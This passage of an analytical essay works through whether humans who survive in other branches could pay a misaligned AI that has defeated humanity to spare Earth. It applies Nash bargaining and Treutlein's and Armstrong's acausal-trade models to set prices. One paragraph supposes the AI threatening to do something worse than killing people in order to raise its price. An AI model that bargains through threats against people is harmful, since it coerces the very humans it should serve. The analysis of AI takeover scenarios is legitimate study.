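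Matolcsi's main answer is still that willing individuals can make the trade without the utilitarians. He wouldn't consider a future very glorious if everybody had become a total utilitarian, or if the rest couldn't act on their values. He also thinks a single person can hold several moral views at once, and compares his own to a parliament. Total utilitarianism has gained ground there over the past year, but the members who simply don't want his friends and their children to die still hold far more than one seat in 100 million. If such members held 1% of the seats across the whole population and spent a thousandth of their share on the trade, they would contribute 1 part in 100,000 of the universe, about 55 times what the 1,440 people give. This assumes that each faction spends in proportion to its seats, since small factions would get nothing if the majority decided everything.

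One commenter had known adults who made such promises to themselves, but called this untypical and wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Matolcsi also accuses some of the trade's critics of inconsistency. If they warn parents that AI will kill their children, he argues, they should either be willing to spend a billionth of humanity's future resources to make that less likely or admit that the children aren't their main concern. This argument might shame people into making a promise today, but it gives the winners no new reason to keep it.

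Still, 1,440 people are only one in 5.6 million of the population. The trade would fail at this price only if almost everyone lost interest in it. Ordinary disagreement wouldn't cause that, but it could happen if people who reflect for long enough all end up with the same values. Nobody in the thread had evidence about whether they would.

### More Earths at home

Others besides Soares asked why the winners wouldn't make their own Earths. One commenter wasn't sure that saving humanity in another branch was better than recreating Earth as a reserve at home, which seemed much easier. Another suggested simulating many possible worlds, finding people who were about to die, and bringing them out of the simulation to live among the winners. A third pointed out that the winners would then only need to ask the AI to kill people instantly and painlessly.

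Winners who want as many Earths as possible would do better to build them than to trade, because each of the 600 billion stars they would give up for one spared Earth could have a new Earth in orbit. Winners who want at least one human society to continue somewhere have no reason to trade either, because their own society already does. A commenter made both arguments and suspected that people who want to save Earth in the losing branches feel, deep down, that there is only one Earth, even though they accept a theory in which there are many. Matolcsi replied that this was probably right, but that he expected every moral theory to end up somewhat incoherent and still thought the trade was worth a few planets.

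A payer needn't be incoherent, though. Many people think it is worse to let someone be killed than to fail to create someone new. Such a payer is choosing between saving 8 billion people from being killed and creating a very large number of new people, not between one Earth and 600 billion. They may give creating new people very little weight.

The trade can also appeal to people who want new Earths, if they would eventually have enough. Suppose a payer would love to have a thousand replicas but sees little point in a thousand more. They can build the thousand with a negligible part of their share and spend some of the rest on the trade. Being able to build Earths at home rules out the trade only for people who would always want more, or who think that a person recreated at home has survived.

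### Between the minimum and the maximum

The 1,440-person figure assumes that the payers set the price at double the AI's minimum and keep the rest of what they were willing to spend. But the AI could work out the winners' maximum in the same way and hold out for more. With w = 0.1 and m = 0.9, the AI's minimum at the ceiling is 9 parts in 100 million. Suppose the winners would give up to 1 part in 1,000, the limit for the aliens in Greenblatt's insurance example. Any payment between the two leaves both sides better off, so the break-even condition alone doesn't determine the price.

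Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, to pick a point in such a range. It starts from what each side would have without a deal, called the disagreement point, and selects the outcome that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Write f for the payment. If both sides value resources linearly over this range, their gains, averaged over all branches, are

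AI: w × (f − 0.00000009)

winners: w × (0.001 − f).

The two gains always add up to the same total. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so the solution is halfway between the minimum and the maximum:

f = (0.00000009 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.0005.

The winners give 5 parts in 10,000, about 5,600 times the AI's minimum. Under Matolcsi's equal division, that equals the entire shares of 4 million people, compared with 720 people at the AI's minimum.

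The payers' maximum drives this result. The AI's cost hardly matters, because even if sparing people delayed it by only a month, the price would still be almost exactly 5 in 10,000. The more the winners care about Earth, the more they pay:

| Most the winners would give | Payment if they split the gain equally | Whole shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in a million | 5.5 in 10 million | about 4,400 |
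| 1 in 10 million | 9.5 in 100 million | 760 |

The top row is probably too high for the original bargain, because Greenblatt's aliens were insuring their own lives, while these winners are safe and would be paying to save other people.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses bargaining theory to study agents who cooperate across a large universe without communicating. Treutlein acknowledges that these agents don't bargain, but argues that they still have to settle on one of many possible compromises. A solution that follows from a few plausible axioms could serve as a Schelling point, an option that agents who can't communicate expect one another to choose. For the Nash solution, the axioms include that no joint gain goes unused and that the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each side's utility. Treutlein finds it plausible that if humans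 adopted a simple solution, similar agents would do the same. That judgement may not apply to a misaligned AI if it thinks too differently from humans.

The equal split also assumes equal bargaining power. Treutlein describes an unequal version of the solution in which each side's gain has its own exponent. If the AI's exponent is 0.01 and the winners' is 0.99, the AI gets 1% of the gap between minimum and maximum, and the payment drops to about 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 people's shares. Nothing in the acausal setting determines these exponents. In a standard model where the two sides take turns making offers, the more patient side gets more, but here the two sides don't exchange offers or wait for replies.

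An AI might try to raise the price by adopting a policy of doing something worse to people than killing them if there is no deal. If the payers considered it twice as bad, their maximum would double and the price would rise to about 1 in 1,000. When everyone bargains this way, the result is a disagreement point that Treutlein calls the threat point. Treutlein shows that a deal based on it can leave some players worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein thinks threats shouldn't matter among agents who cooperate only because they reason alike, but doesn't rule out that they could. Winners who refused to respond to threats would keep their original maximum.

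### When the gains curve

Nonlinear payoffs give a different split. In an example Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice values resources linearly, as a paperclip maximiser does. Bob has diminishing returns, so producing x units of utility for him takes ½x² units of any one person's resources. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

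They can do better because the first few units Alice spends on Bob go to the uses he values most, so they are worth a lot to him. Under the Nash solution, she gives him about 1.85 of her 10 units, and he gives her about 3.15 of his 5. Alice ends up with 11.3 and Bob with about 3.85. Bob is 22% better off even though he gave away more than he received. The winners are in Bob's position, since they give up many distant stars for something small that they value highly.

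In the thread's chocolate pie example, Bob gets a slice of order p, where p is his small chance of winning a fight with Alice. This gives a rough limit on what humanity can get from any such deal. Nash's formula gives the same answer if fighting wastes nothing, because without a deal Alice expects 1 − p of the pie and Bob expects p. But if the fight would destroy a tenth of the pie, they can split the tenth they save equally, and Bob gets about 5% of the pie even if p is only 1 in 1,000. People can't gain this way once an AI has defeated them, because there is no fight left to avoid.

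Even a share of about p might be plenty. If humanity wins in one branch in 1,000 and the winners give up everything, they can compensate the AIs for about a thousandth of a universe in each losing branch. At Matolcsi's ceiling, sparing Earth takes a hundred-thousandth of that amount. A patient AI would also want little more for sparing Earth for a billion years than for one year, since most of its loss comes from the initial delay.

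### Partners who may not exist

Armstrong's LessWrong series on acausal trade starts with agents in separate rooms who never meet. Each agent exists only with some probability, and may give up some of its own utility to increase another's. With two agents, once either has given the other x units of utility, it loses x times as much as the other gains from the next small addition. An agent that gives x units therefore loses ½x² in total.

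If both certainly exist, the best they can do is give each other 1 unit. Each pays ½ and gains ½ overall. Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability q. If both follow a policy of giving x, each expects to gain

q × x − ½x².

This is largest when x = q, so each agent gives less than before and expects to gain only ½q². With q = 0.1, the partner is ten times less likely to exist, but the expected gain falls by a factor of a hundred, from 0.5 to 0.005. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". The gain falls once because the partner might not exist and again because both agents respond by offering less.

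Treutlein finds the same effect in a model with two types of agent, each of which can spend resources on either type's goals. As an agent becomes less confident that others have the other type's goals, it gains less by trading. How quickly the gains disappear depends on how fast returns diminish. Treutlein's formulas give these gains, as a percentage of what an agent would get without trade:

| Chance that another agent has the other type's goals | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, with a billion units of resources |
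|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, cutting the chance from 10% to 1% makes the gain about 120 times smaller. With logarithmic returns, the gain is only about 13 times smaller, because the first few resources an agent devotes to the other's goals do so much good that they are worth giving even to an unlikely partner.

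Sparing Earth is harder to scale down than the gifts in these models, because an AI in a given branch either spares people or doesn't. Doubt therefore mostly narrows the range of acceptable prices until no deal is possible. If the AI assigns probability q to the winners being willing to pay at all, the minimum price it will accept rises from 9 parts in 100 million to 9/q parts in 100 million. If the winners will pay at most 1 part in 1,000, a deal remains possible until q falls to about 1 in 11,000.

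Doubt on both sides is much more damaging. Suppose the winners also think there is only a chance q that the AI is the kind that would respond to payment, and they can't find out before paying. The most they would offer falls to q parts in 1,000. The deal then needs

0.00000009 / q ≤ 0.001 × q,

so q² must be at least 0.00009, and q must be at least about 1%. Each side could tolerate odds of 1 in 11,000 if the other had no doubts, but when both have doubts they can tolerate only about 1 in 100. Winners who can study the AI closely enough to pay only when it has spared people avoid this problem, and only the AI's doubts remain.

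### Rival bids

The AI may get competing offers. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turns its last planet into staples. Treutlein shows that under the Nash solution, some traders can sometimes still do better by making a separate deal like this that excludes the others.

Suppose a staple-maker wants Earth itself. It controls as much of reality as the human winners do, and offers 20 parts in 100 million of its resources. Assume that turning Earth into staples wouldn't delay the paperclip maximiser. By sparing people it now gives up the staple-maker's payment as well as its own time, so the winners must pay at least

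9 + 20 = 29 parts in 100 million.

That is the whole share of 2,320 people instead of 720, so the 1,440 people who offered double the old minimum are no longer enough.

If the winners were already splitting the gain equally, a bid of this size would barely affect them, because 29 parts in 100 million is tiny compared with 5 in 10,000. A rival that cared about Earth as much as the winners did would affect them much more. Greenblatt mentioned aliens who might give a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilisation, but was sceptical that they would win the bidding. If these aliens had as many resources as the winners and offered 6 parts in 10,000, the AI's minimum would rise to just over that. If the winners and the AI split the remaining gain equally, the winners would give about 8 parts in 10,000. If the aliens offered more than 1 in 1,000, they would get Earth.

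Matolcsi expects few rivals to want Earth in particular, because most have nothing there to protect. A staple-maker that values resources linearly would be just as happy with Mars, so the AI could sell it Mars and still spare Earth. But such customers could raise the price of Earth indirectly. If the AI can trade every planet in its branch for two planets' worth of paperclips elsewhere, each planet it loses by waiting is worth twice as much to it. The minimum it would accept then doubles from 9 to 18 parts in 100 million, which the 1,440 people can only just cover.

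The aliens that Soares expects to buy copies of people's minds don't need to compete with the winners. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI can copy an upload for free, so it could sell the aliens as many copies as they wanted and still accept the winners' payment for leaving the originals alive.
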